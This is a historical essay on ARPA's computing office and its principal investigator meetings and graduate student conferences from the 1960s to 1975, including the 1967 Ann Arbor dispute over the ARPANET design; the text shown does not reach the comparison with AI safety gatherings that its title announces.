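# ARPA's principal investigator meetings and graduate student conferences, and how AI safety gatherings compare

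## The ARPA computing office and the people it funded

The computing office of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a research agency of the US Defense Department, held principal investigator meetings for the leaders of the projects it funded. The meetings grew out of informal get-togethers in the early 1960s and became annual. From 1968 the office ran a separate conference for the graduate students on its projects. A 1963 mailing list for this small group of researchers includes John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Allen Newell, three founders of artificial intelligence research, and Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse.

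### ARPA and its computing programme

The Eisenhower administration created ARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Robert Taylor, who later ran the agency's computing office, said in *Oral History of Robert (Bob) W. Taylor* (McJones, 2008) that ARPA was meant to react quickly and fund long-term research so that the country would not be surprised like that again.

ARPA got into computing more or less by accident. In June 1961 the Defense Department gave the agency a programme in command and control, which means getting information to commanders and orders to their forces. The programme came with a large computer the Air Force no longer needed and a contract with the System Development Corporation (SDC), a software company in Santa Monica, California. In October 1962 J. C. R. Licklider became the programme's director. He was a psychologist who had taken up computing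 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and at the consulting firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN).

Most people then used a computer by handing in a deck of punched cards and coming back later for a printout. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg (1988), in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, that he thought it ridiculous to base military command on this method, since nobody can write a program in the middle of a battle. He wanted interactive computing, in which a person sits at a console and the machine responds at once. The practical way to provide it was time-sharing, in which one expensive computer switches rapidly among many users. By early 1964 his programme had become the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), a name historians also use for its first two years.

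The office's contractors were the university groups, laboratories and companies that did research under ARPA contracts. A principal investigator (PI) led each funded project and answered to ARPA for it.

*J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) reports that eight of the first nine organisations ARPA's computing office funded in 1963 had work related to time-sharing. The programme's budget was about $9 million in fiscal year 1963 and $14 million in fiscal 1965, which was modest by Pentagon standards but, as Kita notes, larger than any other federal agency's budget for computer research. Licklider estimated that he could pay for about ten laboratories, and that a laboratory needed at least $300,000 to do anything useful. He wanted them in clusters because he had seen neighbouring groups in Cambridge, Massachusetts, do related work and lend one another credibility, whereas with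 an isolated group "nobody knew whether to believe it or not."

### How a director funded a project

Licklider had a secretary and, after some months, a colonel who dealt with visitors looking for money, but no official advisers. He toured laboratories and talked with people he thought able. A colleague warned him that a government employee had to respond to proposals and could not simply write them, so he asked research groups whether they wanted one of the Air Force's surplus computers and what they would do with it. Nobody wanted one, but the conversations produced proposals, some of which he admitted he practically wrote himself. ARPA then issued an order, and an agent such as the Office of Naval Research turned it into a contract and supplied someone to chase the progress reports. Licklider believed that one project went from concept to contract in two weeks. He described his treatment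 by his superior, the ARPA director Jack Ruina, as "benign neglect," since Ruina had much larger programmes to worry about and wanted only a periodic report.

The best-known case came in February 1966. Taylor, who by then ran the office, told ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, that he wanted to build a network connecting the time-sharing computers at the contractors' sites. As Taylor recalled it to McJones, Herzfeld understood at once and moved a million dollars from another programme into Taylor's. In another interview (Computer History Museum, 2017), Taylor was less sure of the sum but said Herzfeld also gave him a post for a programme manager. The network became the ARPANET, which made its first connections in 1969.

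The ARPANET was also an exception to the usual procedure. The office's earlier projects had begun as unsolicited proposals, but for the network it specified what it wanted and invited bids. A group of evaluators ranked BBN second. Taylor chose BBN anyway, because its culture and people resembled those of the groups the office already funded. Selecting contractors this way produces a good deal of shared outlook before anyone meets, so the meetings were probably not its only source.

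So much discretion had drawbacks. Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute, had proposed to build an interactive workstation around a local computer. Licklider asked him instead to connect a display to SDC's machine in Santa Monica and use its planned time-sharing system. Kita quotes Engelbart as saying the first year was "very unproductive" for his project's purposes. Such decisions also made the contractors depend on each other's unfinished work, which gave them practical reasons to talk.

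Licklider expected researchers to talk to one another in return for his funding. Before funding Project MAC, MIT's large time-sharing project, he asked for a summer study that would bring in people from across the industry. He wanted MIT researchers to visit SDC and to take time away from their own work for meetings about where the field should go. He preferred to keep his wish for "a lot of help" out of the written proposal. So attending these meetings was never quite as voluntary as attending an academic conference, even if people enjoyed them.

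### The directors

The office's directors came from the same small community as its contractors, and each helped choose the next. The dates below come from three sources: History of Computer Communications' *Networking* for the 1964 handover, SNAC (an index of archival records) for Taylor's term, and Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* for Roberts's departure.

| Director | In office | Route to the post |
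|---|---|---|
| J. C. R. Licklider | October 1962 to July 1964 | Came from BBN after talks with Ruina |
| Ivan Sutherland | September 1964 to 1966 | Computer graphics researcher, aged 26; Licklider recommended him |
| Robert Taylor | 1966 to 1969 | Research manager at the space agency NASA; Sutherland's deputy from 1965 |
| Lawrence Roberts | 1969 to September 1973 | PI at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory; Taylor recruited him to run the network project |

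Taylor told McJones that he asked Roberts to join ARPA several times a month during 1966, but Roberts kept refusing because he wanted to go on with his graphics research. Taylor then found out that ARPA supplied 51 per cent of Lincoln Laboratory's funding. At his request, Herzfeld telephoned the laboratory's director and suggested that it would be in everyone's best interest for Roberts to accept. Roberts took the job a few weeks later. Taylor told this story more than forty years afterwards, with some relish and some animus, but it still suggests that ARPA's recruiting relied on pressure as well as good company and shared vision.

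### Gatherings before the annual meeting

Licklider had learned the value of intensive talk before he joined ARPA. After the Second World War he faithfully attended the weekly circle of the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, where 40 or 50 people met for a couple of hours. He also took part in MIT's summer studies, which put physicists, mathematicians and others to work on one military problem for two or three months. At BBN he tried to create a small version of Wiener's circle to discuss the concept of systems. He put many hours into it, but in 1988 he could not say what had come of it.

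At ARPA, Licklider began by inviting officials who funded computing elsewhere in the government to his office to compare what each was supporting. He remembered these meetings as roughly monthly for a time, and as "fairly factual." The officials did not formally divide up the field, but they learned what each was willing to fund. The Office of Naval Research, for instance, would fund artificial intelligence when most of the others were afraid to try. Taylor, who was then at NASA, was one of the guests, and as soon as he walked in, Licklider started talking to him about Taylor's thesis on how people locate sounds. The two became close friends, and Licklider and Sutherland later recruited Taylor to the office. This is the clearest case of one of these early meetings leading to an appointment, although Taylor had also been funding Engelbart, and Licklider might well have found him that way.

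Licklider was even less formal with his researchers. He encouraged them to visit each other, and he gathered them around the meetings of computer societies, which many of them would have attended anyway. "We would get our gang together," he told Aspray and Norberg, and they would talk until late at night, perhaps over a little alcohol. He also held at least one larger discussion at SDC, and possibly two or three, with about twenty people around a table and no tight agenda. These sessions helped him find people as much as they helped the researchers exchange results. By his own account, they helped him see who was lively and who was interested in what.

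The habit continued after Licklider left the directorship. In November 1964, when he was at IBM, he took a train with Sutherland, Roberts and other ARPA scientists to a congress on information systems in Hot Springs, Virginia. History of Computer Communications describes intense conversation on the journey and quotes Roberts as saying that discussions at the congress persuaded him to work on communication between computers. Taylor, however, maintained that Roberts showed little enthusiasm for a network experiment in 1965, that his research in 1966 had nothing to do with networking, and that his publications bear this out. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a researcher can find a problem important and still not want to administer it from the Pentagon. But Roberts's recollection is weak evidence of the congress's effect, because it came years later, after the project had made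 him famous.

Licklider said the researchers had organised themselves "a little bit into a community," with some competition and some cooperation, and that a field had come out of it. When Norberg asked whether any particular mechanism had stimulated that community, Licklider replied that he had been good at picking people, then talked about his efforts to make friends in the Pentagon, without mentioning meetings.

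### The memo to the "Intergalactic Computer Network"

Licklider's memorandum of 23 April 1963, *Topics for Discussion at the Forthcoming Meeting*, shows what he hoped a meeting of his contractors would accomplish. It is addressed to "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network" and is famous for passages that look like a forecast of the Internet. Licklider (1963) began by apologising for having to postpone the meeting, planned for 3 May in Palo Alto, California, because his office had just received an urgent task. His new target date was 10 May, also in Palo Alto. The distribution list has seventeen names at nine organisations: SDC, the Stanford Research Institute, Stanford, Berkeley, UCLA, the Carnegie Institute of Technology, MIT and two companies, Information International and Thompson Ramo Wooldridge.

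Licklider admitted that he felt the need for the meeting intuitively and could not lay out its purpose clearly, but he came close. He argued that each researcher needed more software and hardware than he could create alone in a reasonable time. Several groups were about to write compilers, debugging tools and time-sharing systems. Licklider wanted them to find out who depended on whom and to see each other's plans together on one blackboard "before the plans are entirely crystalized," so that they could judge where common conventions would help. He saw little point in every centre inventing its own symbol for the same elementary command, though he did not want rigid rules.

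Later in the memo, Licklider imagines himself at a console at SDC, analysing data from a listening experiment without a program to plot the results. He searches the other centres, finds a suitable program on a disc in Berkeley and borrows it, ideally without having to care which computer runs it. He envisages a system of at least four large computers and perhaps six or eight small ones, but expects most of them to operate together only rarely.

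Taylor told McJones that he had not taken Licklider's memo to be about a computer network. He understood the "network" to mean Licklider's principal investigators around the country, though he conceded that Licklider may also have had computers in mind. Taylor was not on the distribution list, and he tended to see networks socially. He said his main motive for the ARPANET was to extend nationally the communities he had watched form around individual time-sharing systems. Still, the memo's wording gives his reading some support. It refers to "members and affiliates," which describes people better than computers, and Licklider remarked that readers might have noticed from the heading that he was at a loss for a name for the overall enterprise. He also used "Intergalactic Network" as a nickname for the specialists he gathered to exchange ideas.

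Kita instead sees the memo as continuing a plan for linked computers that Licklider had sketched in a 1960 paper, where he imagined "thinking centers" connected by communication lines. Licklider's later statements support her view. He told History of Computer Communications that the term was an intentionally grandiloquent way to describe an idea he did not expect to achieve soon, because getting time-sharing to work took everything the office had. In an interview from the Computer History Museum (2016), he added that people had discussed networks between 1962 and 1964, but not as seriously as they did from 1967 to 1969.

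The body of the memo mostly supports Kita, since many of its pages are about connected machines. But the heading is addressed to a group of people, and the two senses are related. The centres would have to agree on languages and conventions before they could borrow a program from Berkeley, and their leaders had to meet to reach that agreement.

Whether they met on 10 May is uncertain. Kita dates the meeting to 25 April, but the memo's text rules that out. The confusion may come from a copy of the memo in Stanford's archive, listed under Licklider (1963), *ARPA Project Univ. of Calif., Berkeley*, which the archive dates to 25 April. In March 2026, Fidelman (2026) asked in *May 10, 1963*, a message to a mailing list on Internet history, whether the meeting had ever taken place.

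### Documented meetings

- **1962 to 1964, Licklider's office at the Pentagon.** Government funders of computing met, perhaps monthly. The frequency rests on Licklider's memory.
- **Between 1962 and 1964, SDC, Santa Monica.** About twenty computer researchers held an open discussion. The exact date is uncertain, as is the number of such meetings.
- **10 May 1963, Palo Alto.** Licklider's new target date for the contractors' meeting planned for 3 May. Unconfirmed.
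- **1964, date and place uncertain.** In a memo of 18 February, Licklider (1964), in *ARPA Project Univ. of Calif., Berkeley*, proposed a meeting on aims, objectives and plans. Unconfirmed.
- **November 1964, Hot Springs, Virginia.** ARPA researchers travelled together to a congress that another organisation, the MITRE Corporation, sponsored.
- **1967.** Taylor announced his plans for a network at a meeting of his principal investigators, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute.
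- **Summer 1968.** IPTO held its first graduate student conference.
- **March 1975, San Diego.** IPTO held a meeting for which Heart and Sher (1975), in *Control and Monitoring Systems Using Packet Technology*, wrote a position paper.

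## How to run a meeting of funded research leaders

After Licklider's evening get-togethers became an annual PI meeting, someone at ARPA had to decide who came, how long they stayed and who talked. The office left few records of these decisions. The historian Arthur Norberg, who read the agendas from 1965 to about 1971, called them "very opaque." The agendas listed a discussion among the investigators and an exchange of information about projects, but did not indicate which projects mattered most.

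The best descriptions of the format come from the memories of two participants. Roberts, who helped run the meetings from 1967, described them in *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts* (Norberg, 1989). Alan Kay, who later designed the programming language Smalltalk, recalled in *The Early History of Smalltalk* a three-day meeting he saw as a University of Utah graduate student, at a ski lodge in Alta, Utah. About 20 contractors sat in the middle, and the Utah graduate students sat in a ring around them. Toward the end, Taylor asked the students for comments, and one of them proposed a yearly meeting for graduate students, which Taylor set up for the next summer. Kay gives no year for the Alta meeting, but it was probably early 1968, because the 1967 meeting took place in Michigan and the first student conference followed in summer 1968.

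### Whom to invite, and how many

The office invited the people it was already paying. An organiser who follows this rule does not have to rank anyone by reputation, and everyone who attends has current work to report. By contrast, Kay's memoir describes a 1969 conference on extensible programming languages, which let users add new constructions. Almost every famous name in the field attended, and Kay remembered a religious war over poorly thought-out ideas that nobody had implemented. During the argument, Ned Irons presented a system that had been working for several years, and Kay found it more elegant than most of the proposals. This is one man's impression of one conference, but it suggests why a funder might ask people to report on projects instead of inviting eminent people to debate.

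The drawback is that one office chose everyone in the room. Roberts recalled that people from the Defense Communications Agency stood up during his speeches about the network and booed and hissed. They insisted that its buffers, the memory that holds messages in transit, would run out. Computer researchers did not object this way. Roberts turned out to be right about the network, but an organiser cannot know beforehand which outsiders are wrong. Inviting only grantees leaves out most of the people who would reject a project's premises.

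Twenty is a convenient number of investigators. Assuming each gets an hour, their sessions fill about three days, the length of the Alta meeting. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so twenty investigators make 190 pairs. Sixty investigators would need three times as many hours and make 1,770 pairs, more than nine times as many.

| | 20 investigators | 60 investigators |
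|---|---|---|
| Time needed for one-hour sessions | 20 hours | 60 hours |
| Days needed, at seven hours a day | About 3 | Between 8 and 9 |
| Possible pairs | 190 | 1,770 |
| Session length if everyone must fit into 20 hours | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Discussion time per listener, if half of each such session is discussion | About 95 seconds | About 10 seconds |

An organiser with sixty investigators cannot give each of them an hour in front of the whole group in three days. Twenty-minute sessions leave hardly any time for questions. If only a third of the investigators speak, the rest only listen. Three parallel rooms of twenty would allow hour-long sessions within three days, but then only 570 of the 1,770 pairs of investigators would share a room, and the funder could listen in only one room at a time.

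ARPA was moving towards this problem. Licklider's 1963 distribution list had 17 names, and the list of attendees in 1971 filled two pages (ARPA, 1971). Roberts remembered raising the office's annual spending from about $16 million to about $50 million. The congressional figures that Norberg showed him rose only from $18 million in 1967 to about $28 million in 1971, though Roberts suspected that a budget category was missing. Spending grew by either account, so there was more work to report.

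The work had also become more varied. For the February 1971 meeting in San Diego, Feigenbaum's *ARPA Contractors Meeting* (1971) summarised Stanford's artificial intelligence project, while RAND's *ARPA Contractors Meeting* (1971) covered a programme on climate dynamics. A climate modeller and an AI researcher could not easily find the weak points in each other's research. When a field is widening, a meeting is therefore harder to run than its size suggests, because investigators who share only a funder can have far fewer useful conversations than the same number who share methods.

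### Where, and for how long

A lodge in the mountains keeps people together after the last talk. This matters because meals are better for conversation than presentations, where people mostly watch each other. Nine meals at tables of four seat each person with at most 27 others. With some deliberate mixing, that is enough in principle for everyone in a group of twenty to eat with all 19 colleagues, but in a group of sixty it covers fewer than half of the other 59.

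Kay did not describe the meals or evenings at Alta. The evidence that informal talk mattered comes mainly from earlier gatherings, such as Licklider's late-night sessions and the 1964 congress in Hot Springs, and nobody compared a lodge with an ordinary conference room. The office did not always choose remote places. It met in San Diego twice in the 1970s, and contractors such as Network Analysis Corporation prepared summaries for a December 1971 meeting in Washington (*ARPA Contractors Meeting*, 1971). Defence officials can easily attend a meeting in Washington, which helps if the aim is to win their support, but they can also easily leave.

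Utah students were able to watch the meeting at Alta because it was held in their state. One of them, Kay, had not heard of ARPA when he arrived at Utah in autumn 1966. By the end of the meeting, he had watched about 20 of its contractors at work for three days. An organiser who moves the meeting among the contractors' home regions can give a different group of students the same chance each year, at little travel cost.

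Kay had already picked up the community's outlook before the meeting. David Evans, who led the Utah group, gave every newcomer a copy of Sutherland's thesis on Sketchpad, a pioneering drawing program. In early 1967 Engelbart visited Utah with his own film projector to show what his system could do, and Kay immediately adopted many of the ideas for a small computer he was designing. The thesis and the demonstration had given Kay much of what a retreat is supposed to provide, but at the meeting he could also see the whole group at once, including how its members treated one another.

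### Who speaks, and about what

According to Roberts, the investigators generally took turns presenting what they were doing. There were typically no general topics, although he thought that in later years they might all have discussed artificial intelligence and where it was going. When everybody has to present, nobody is there only to judge, which probably helped the investigators see themselves as colleagues. The funder also gets an overview that no single site visit provides.

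The drawback is that a progress report is better at showing a funder what a researcher has done than at showing colleagues what they could use. Roberts had found it hard to share usable work in his own research at Lincoln Laboratory. He had written his programs for the TX-2, a one-of-a-kind computer, so they were useless to the rest of the world. Other researchers could learn about them only from published papers, which he called a very slow process. Researchers could learn the idea behind a program sooner from a talk at a PI meeting than from a paper, but they couldn't get the program itself that way. This limited how far even good talks could spread results in the 1960s.

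In 1967 the office gave part of the meeting to a subject of its own, the proposed network. Roberts described this as a new concept. Kay remembered another lodge meeting with a set subject, in this case education, held in Park City, Utah, in the spring after Alta. Minsky gave what Kay called a "terrific diatribe" against traditional schooling. The talk introduced Kay to the ideas of the psychologist Jean Piaget and of Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT. Later in 1968 he visited Papert and others who were teaching children to program in schools in Lexington, Massachusetts. He came away convinced that a personal computer should be a medium children could grow up with. Until then, like Engelbart, he had thought of it as something like a vehicle, which people could learn to drive in high school.

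Few talks from this period can be linked so clearly to someone's later research, though Kay gave the visit more credit than the talk and warned his readers that histories "should not be believed very seriously." Minsky was not reporting on a project, and by Kay's account he did not need to make any claims about computers and children to make his point. A programme of only progress reports would have had no place for such a talk. An organiser could reserve one session in five for a common subject, which in a twenty-hour meeting would leave 48 minutes for each of twenty investigators.

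By 1971 contractors were also reporting in writing. Feigenbaum's four-page report was an insert for a meeting notebook, and RAND's summary was about as long. UCSB's *ARPA Contractors Meeting January, 1973* (1973) and MIT's *ARPA Contractors Meeting* (1974) continued the practice. A conscientious investigator can read twenty summaries of three or four pages each, 60 to 80 pages in all, on the way to the meeting. With sixty summaries the total is about 200 pages, and most people will read only the ones they already care about. If participants read the summaries, speakers can skip the list of accomplishments and spend their hour on what has gone wrong, though it is not known whether ARPA's contractors did this.

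The notebooks recorded what each group brought to the meeting, but not what the others thought of it. Norberg asked whether anyone was assigned to sum up at the end, and Roberts answered, "No, it was basically an interchange between all of the PIs." Having no record of the discussion may have helped people speak freely, but it also meant that anyone absent depended on gossip and that the office had no agreed account of the investigators' conclusions. A modern organiser could write down decisions and offers of help but leave criticism unrecorded.

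### Who may criticise

Taylor later recalled making each investigator give a talk and then face criticism from the others. He wanted the investigators to argue with one another, and he left the technical objections to them.

Taylor had good reason to have his investigators argue in front of him. He had a master's degree in psychology, and he told McJones that he had refused to go on to a doctorate because it would have meant courses in clinical and social psychology, which did not interest him. He could judge people and broad directions well, but he could hardly have matched his investigators on the details of a processor or an operating system. When two of them disagreed, he could learn where a project was weak and how its leader handled a challenge. A written report would have given him neither, and a site visit, where the host controls the demonstration, would probably have given him little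 of either.

Mutual criticism could help the investigators as well. Listeners who mean to object have to follow the argument, so they are more likely to absorb the results than those who listen passively. Criticism could also create a shared identity, in which belonging to the group meant being able to defend one's work before it. These effects are plausible but poorly documented. Taylor was describing his own technique, and people tend to remember their own techniques as successful. Kay confirms that Taylor asked for comments, even from the outer ring, but does not describe any quarrels among the contractors at Alta. Kay later worked under Taylor at Xerox's research centre, PARC, and History of Computer Communications quotes him as saying that Taylor "created maximum synergy in the room." The remark is about Taylor's leadership at PARC, so it supports his reputation for running meetings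 more than it does any particular effect of the PI meetings.

The method depends on critics knowing enough to be useful, which became harder as the office's work broadened. By 1975 it had seven programmes, ranging from speech processing to computer memory and climate. The critics also had interests of their own. *Request for Information* (Weiner, 1975) went to every principal investigator that February on behalf of a working group that Licklider and a colleague had set up to propose policies for procuring computing resources. The group's members included McCarthy and Sutherland. Laboratories that hope for the same machines have a stake in each other's plans, so they may attack a rival's project or tacitly agree not to embarrass each other. An organiser can look for such an agreement by counting the sessions that end without a substantive objection.

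Status can also affect how openly people speak. At Alta, the students sat in an outer ring and spoke when Taylor asked them to, near the end of the third day. If he had opened every discussion to them, the contractors might have heard objections from the people who did much of the programming, but they might also have become more careful about admitting mistakes in front of their own students. The seating let the students listen and kept the discussion mainly among equals, which seems a reasonable compromise for a first attempt.

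### What the funder does in the room

Investigators at a PI meeting speak in front of the person who decides whether to renew their contracts. This is the main reason to doubt that such meetings are as frank as their organisers remember. If an investigator admits that a line of work has stalled, colleagues may suggest a solution, but the funder may decide the money would do more good elsewhere.

Roberts did draw conclusions of this kind. He told MIT that he no longer wanted to pay for work on compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions, because he did not want to fund research that would bring at most a 10 per cent improvement. The office also stopped funding new operating systems after one, TENEX, succeeded. The university researchers were upset, and their administrators disliked the interference. Roberts did not say that he had formed his view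 of compilers at a PI meeting. But investigators who knew of the decision had a reason to exaggerate modest progress at the meetings, and the others present had a reason not to correct them.

This incentive is stronger the sooner the next funding decision is due. When Roberts arrived, Licklider's funding for Project MAC already ran three years ahead, and most of the office's other projects had also received money well in advance. Researchers with secure funding risk less by speaking frankly in front of their sponsor, which may explain some of the candour that participants credited to Taylor's chairmanship. An organiser who wants frank discussion today could hold the meeting just after renewals, when the funder has least to decide, or have someone other than the programme manager lead it.

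The funder could also leave the room for part of the time. At ARPA that would have defeated one purpose of the meeting, which was to learn what contractors were doing, but the office had other ways to find out. Roberts spent much of his first year as the office's chief scientist interviewing researchers about their projects. In December 1974, while running the office for a second time, Licklider proposed a trip to Palo Alto, chiefly to improve his understanding of McCarthy's programme (*A Visit from Me to You*, Licklider, 1974). DARPA's *Request for Network Message Address* (1973) invited investigators to reach the office by network mail, provided they kept their messages brief. By the mid-1970s the funder no longer needed an annual meeting to learn the facts about a project. But visits and mail could not easily replace hearing the heads of several laboratories discuss another laboratory's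 work.

At Alta, Taylor asked a question and acted on the answer, while in 1967 Roberts presented the network as a project that ARPA was going to take on. An announcement by the funder gets attention, but in the discussion that follows, the investigators have to work out whether they are giving advice or negotiating terms, so it helps to tell them which.

### San Diego, March 1975

More documents survive from the meeting of 12 to 14 March 1975, in San Diego, than from the earlier ones. Like Alta, it lasted three days. Most of the surviving documents summarize work done in 1974. In *ARPA Contractors Meeting*, Bryan (1975) wrote three pages on networking at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Under the same title, Norton (1975) and Watson (1975) each wrote four pages for the Augmentation Research Center, Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory's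 *ARPA Contractors Meeting* (1975) is another in the series.

*1974 ARPA Project Summary* (McCarthy, 1975) is a good example of such a summary. McCarthy's laboratory had used a proof-checking program to set out the programming language Pascal as a system of axioms, a step towards proving that programs are correct. It had got two robot arms to work together on assembly tasks that one arm could not manage. One of its programs could write a few short programs, such as one that sorts three elements. McCarthy closed by reporting that six members of staff had published doctoral dissertations and that 32 other graduate students had received direct support. He mentioned no failures or abandoned projects and did not connect any of the work with a military use.

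Heart and Sher, of BBN, wrote a position paper rather than a report of results. They proposed that ARPA study whether packet switching, the technique behind the ARPANET, could replace the miles of wire in aircraft, ships and buildings. Each instrument would have a small module that sent and received addressed packets of data over one shared line. They guessed that a module would cost $1,000 in 1975 and perhaps $10 within five to ten years. They named spacecraft and aircraft as the most likely first uses, and one of their four questions was where the technology might pass from the military to the civilian sector.

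Together, the two documents suggest that the meeting was used both to report on the year's work and to promote new programmes. They do not show that promotion had replaced reporting, because only one position paper is available, no earlier ones exist to compare it with, and contractors had been writing yearly summaries since at least 1971. Roberts had also already used the 1967 meeting to promote a new programme. McCarthy's summary shows no sign that contractors were under orders to justify their research by its military value.

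Better evidence of a change is a long message that Licklider sent to McCarthy, Newell and four other people in AI research on 2 April, less than three weeks after the meeting. It survives in the same computer file as Heart and Sher's paper. ARPA's new director, George Heilmeier, wanted the office's university AI groups to work on problems of real use to the Defense Department. The agency had spent more than $50 million on AI in over ten years, and defence officials who asked what they had got for it usually heard "I don't know" or "nothing." Licklider reminded his readers that many of his remarks at the recent PI conference had been about this pressure. He had told them there about Heilmeier's "silver bullets," a small set of favoured military applications that included sonar.

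The office director had therefore used part of the San Diego meeting to warn investigators about his own superiors. Warning them is a different task from getting them to argue about each other's research, and a full meeting was not ideal for it. Licklider now thought the problem was deeper than he had realised in March. He wrote that he would much rather discuss it with each person individually, face to face or by phone, so he could respond to their reactions as they came. He asked them to share the message only with colleagues who would respect its sensitivity.

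Investigators were thinking about funding before they reached San Diego. In a letter filed on 21 February, the Stanford AI Lab (1975) thanked Licklider for his detailed comments on its funding proposal. Its group leaders now had a reasonably clear picture of the criteria they had to meet, and the lab hoped to send him a revised version by 6 March, six days before the meeting opened. Anyone from Stanford who spoke there would have been addressing the man who was considering their lab's proposal. The pressure grew after the meeting. Licklider reported on 1 April that ARPA would extend some AI contracts for only a short term, such as six months, while it redirected the work. Researchers on such short extensions could admit problems much less freely than Project MAC could when it had three years of funding in hand.

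McCarthy had put formal reasoning, the work on proofs, first in his summary for the meeting. In late August an ARPA official told him that headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on it, because understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on tangible defence problems (message filed with *Stanford Proposal*, Russell, 1975). The official found the "reorientation" of Stanford's computer vision work very helpful. Nothing suggests that other investigators had criticised the proof work in San Diego, or that their opinion would have made a difference.

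In response, Licklider suggested in his April message bringing several industrial contractors and military laboratories into the community, so that university groups would have engineers and users to work with. This would have changed who attended the meeting. He expected the basic research to benefit from more tests of its ideas and a larger audience. He also planned to bring the leaders of the AI projects to ARPA to talk with Heilmeier and the new deputy director, and to try to influence them in person.

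## Putting a disputed proposal to the meeting: the ARPANET in 1967

In spring 1967 the office held its annual PI meeting at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor and told the contractors that their computers would join a network. Living Internet's *Lawrence Roberts Manages The ARPANET Program* dates the session to April. Many of the contractors disliked the plan. Taylor, Roberts and Wesley Clark, a computer designer at Washington University in St. Louis, all later described the dispute, so it is easier to follow than any other at a PI meeting.

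### What the contractors stood to lose

After Herzfeld approved the project in February 1966, Taylor spent much of the year visiting contractors one at a time to tell them what he was planning. He told Pelkey (2010), in *Interview of Robert William “Bob” Taylor*, that their reactions varied widely. Some realised that they might have to give some of their computing time ("cycles") to people outside their own community, and "got very provincial about it."

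They had reason to worry, because a time-sharing computer slows down as more people use it, and the network would let in users the laboratory had not chosen. The drawbacks would also come before the benefits, since the first laboratories to join would have hardly anyone to connect to.

The network would also take staff time. *Planning the ARPANET*, from History of Computer Communications, quotes Licklider, who ran Project MAC in the late 1960s, as estimating that it would take at least 10 per cent of his laboratory's effort. He loved the network, but his staff disliked it and cared more about their own research. Licklider thought Roberts needed 10 or 15 per cent of everybody's effort because a small experiment would not prove much.

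Roberts told Norberg that the researchers supported sharing as a philosophy but in practice wanted to buy their own machines and "hide in the corner" with them. He named Minsky and McCarthy as examples. Taylor and Licklider also remembered the reluctance, and Licklider was describing his own staff. Their accounts support Roberts's, though he may have been tempted to exaggerate resistance he had overcome.

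### The argument at Ann Arbor

The network was not on the agenda. Roberts said that he just started talking about it at some point, and that investigators such as Minsky still gave their usual reports. But Clark could recall no other subject when he was interviewed for *Interview of Wesley (Wes) Clark* (Pelkey, 2010). He may just have forgotten the routine reports, since he remembered a lively discussion of the network, with "a lot of argument."

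Taylor told McJones in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert (Bob) Taylor* (2008) that he had announced at the meeting that ARPA was going to build the network. Roberts also recalled telling the investigators that it would happen and that they would be involved. Because ARPA had already decided to build the network, the investigators could only argue about how it should work.

According to a later history by Bolt Beranek and Newman, much of the meeting was spent discussing a plan in which each computer would call the others over ordinary dial-up telephone lines. A program inside each contractor's computer would decide how to reach the destination and send the message. Every laboratory would have to fit network software into its own operating system and use some of its computing time to run it.

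According to Clark, each investigator was trying to work out how his big machine would communicate with all the others, while promoting his own approach to the language they would use. He called this an "N squared" problem, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of machines, as it does with people at a meeting. Hauben reports in *Behind the Net* that ARPA had a list of 19 possible sites by that autumn. With one machine at each, there would be 171 pairs. Clark pointed out that there were only a few types of machine, so the number of technically different pairings would have been much smaller, but each investigator was defending a particular machine.

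Taylor worried instead about an idea Roberts had mentioned to him, which was to control the whole network from one central computer, perhaps at the Strategic Air Command base in Omaha, Nebraska. Taylor distrusted centralised control of anything, which he put down partly to the mood of the 1960s, but he had no alternative. He had asked Licklider and Clark separately, and both agreed it was a bad idea, but at that point neither could suggest a better one.

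Near the end of the meeting, Clark passed a note to Taylor, who was chairing. Clark remembered writing, "I see what to do." He did not think Taylor read it until after the meeting. On the way to the airport, Clark explained that each site should have a small computer just for the network. The small computers would pass messages among themselves, and each big machine would communicate only with the small one beside it. He told Taylor and Roberts that they had the network inside out. Evans, the investigator from Utah, said the idea sounded right to him. The small computers became the Interface Message Processors, or IMPs.

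The accounts of this episode differ:

| Account | Where Clark proposed the idea | Who else was there | What the idea replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, 1988 | In a cab, after passing a note at the meeting | Taylor, Roberts, Evans and Al Blue, the office's administrator | Big machines that each had to deal with all the others |
| Taylor, 1988 | In a car; he mentioned no note | Roberts and possibly Licklider | A central controlling computer |
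| Roberts, 1989 | In a cab | He did not list the passengers | Network software inside each machine |
| Taylor, 2008 | In a rented car that he drove himself, after a note | Roberts, Evans and Blue | A central controlling computer |
| Bolt Beranek and Newman's history | At some point in the meeting | The contractors | Dial-up lines and a program inside each machine |

The important question is whether Clark explained his idea to the contractors or only to the people in the car. All three men say he explained it in the car, and the company's history may have combined the note and the ride into one event. If he explained it only in the car, the contractors spent the meeting arguing about a design that the office was about to drop, and only two of them, Clark and Evans, heard the alternative that day. (History of Computer Communications quotes Taylor as calling the car a taxi, which he does not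 do in the transcript of either interview, but this hardly matters.)

Each man also remembered the idea as the answer to the problem that had been bothering him. Roberts's version agrees with the company's history, which does not mention a central computer. Computer History Museum's *Clark, Wesley A. interview*, a catalogue summary, states that Roberts favoured one, but Clark did not mention a central computer when he described the discussion to Pelkey. It was probably an option Roberts had raised with Taylor, not the main plan put to the contractors. Taylor said Roberts was not firmly committed to it.

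### How far the IMP met the objections

The IMP would find a route for each message, check it for errors and send it again if necessary. The contractors' own computers would not have to do this work, so the network would take less of their computing time and their programmers' effort. Bolt Beranek and Newman also say that ARPA could build a network of identical small machines sooner than one that depended on every laboratory's operating system, and could change it later without asking each laboratory to rewrite its software. The main disadvantage was the cost of another computer at every site.

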